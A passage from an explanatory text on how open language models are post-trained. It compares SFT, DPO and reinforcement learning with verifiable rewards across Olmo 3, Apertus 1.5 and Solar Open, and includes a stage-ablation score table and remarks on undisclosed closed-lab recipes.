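| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion parameters (2026) | SFT, reinforcement learning, online DPO, self-distillation |
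| Apertus 1.5, 70 billion parameters (2026) | SFT, reinforcement learning, offline DPO, online DPO |

Most of the reinforcement learning in this table is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the response to determine the reward. The program compares a mathematical answer with the known one, runs code against test cases, or checks that a text obeys an instruction such as a word limit. In RLHF, the reward is instead a learned estimate of what people like.

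In Olmo 3, about 80% of the prompts in the reinforcement learning set for reasoning models have rewards of this kind. The rest are general chat prompts, where a language model scores the response between 0 and 1. This judge follows written instructions and wasn't trained on human comparisons for the purpose, so its scores are a third kind of reward. When Ettinger and colleagues trained only on checkable instructions, the model followed instructions better but its chat responses got worse. Mixing in the judged prompts prevented the decline.

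The proofs that RLHF and DPO share a solution don't apply to the Olmo 3 reinforcement learning stage, because its objective has no KL penalty and therefore no β or reference model. A response that passes the check earns full reward, however unlikely the model was to produce it before this stage. DPO and reinforcement learning have different objectives in this recipe, so a developer can sensibly use both, one stage for each.

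Ettinger and colleagues used DPO before reinforcement learning because further SFT had stopped helping. When they continued SFT on responses from the larger Qwen3 model, their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they used the same responses as the preferred responses in DPO pairs, the score rose to 72.9. They also tested reinforcement learning without DPO.

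| Stages | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

These scores come from single runs. The comparison doesn't include DPO after reinforcement learning, so it supports having a DPO stage more strongly than it supports putting that stage before reinforcement learning. The gains also depend on the preference pairs, which Ettinger and colleagues designed to contrast strong and weak reasoning. They note that most developers of recent reasoning models had left out preference training, though SmolLM3 was an exception.

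In Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues used DPO for a different purpose, to train for qualities that a program can't easily check, such as helpfulness and honesty. It came after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. They had hoped to use only online DPO, but it made the larger model's responses short and brittle, so they added a round of offline DPO before it. The smaller model had one further stage, in which a judge wrote feedback based on a published charter of principles and the model learned to answer as it would have with that feedback in its prompt.

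According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning follows SFT because SFT teaches individual reasoning skills, which reinforcement learning then combines. The SFT data also included successful responses from early reinforcement learning runs, so the two stages aren't fully separate.

Developers train reasoning models mainly with reinforcement learning, and Lambert expects this to draw investment back to reinforcement learning for preferences too. He thinks the investment will eventually make the software more robust and keep reinforcement learning ahead of DPO. In his view, DPO has survived despite slightly lower scores because it lets developers test changes to the data quickly, and the data matter more than the algorithm. Apertus 1.5 only partly fits his prediction, because Xu and colleagues reused their reinforcement learning software for the preference stage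 but ran online DPO on it.

### What closed laboratories do not disclose

This evidence comes almost entirely from developers who publish their methods. Xu and colleagues point out that the most capable language models are available only through proprietary interfaces, and the strongest open-weight models usually come without their data, code or training recipes. In 2022, OpenAI described using PPO to train models to follow written instructions, but that is weak evidence about how it trains the models it sells in 2026.

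For a typical closed model, outsiders can't verify the order of the stages, the preference loss, the value of β or the source of the compared responses. They also can't tell how many labels came from people, or how much of the reward in reinforcement learning came from preferences rather than programs. They therefore can't infer from DPO's popularity among open developers how common it is in the leading commercial models.

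Researchers need more than a model's final weights to see what each stage of training changed. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied how training after the base model changes what language models do with the information they hold. It covered six open-weight base models, but the researchers could follow the change stage by stage in only three, because only the developers of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5 had released a checkpoint after each stage.
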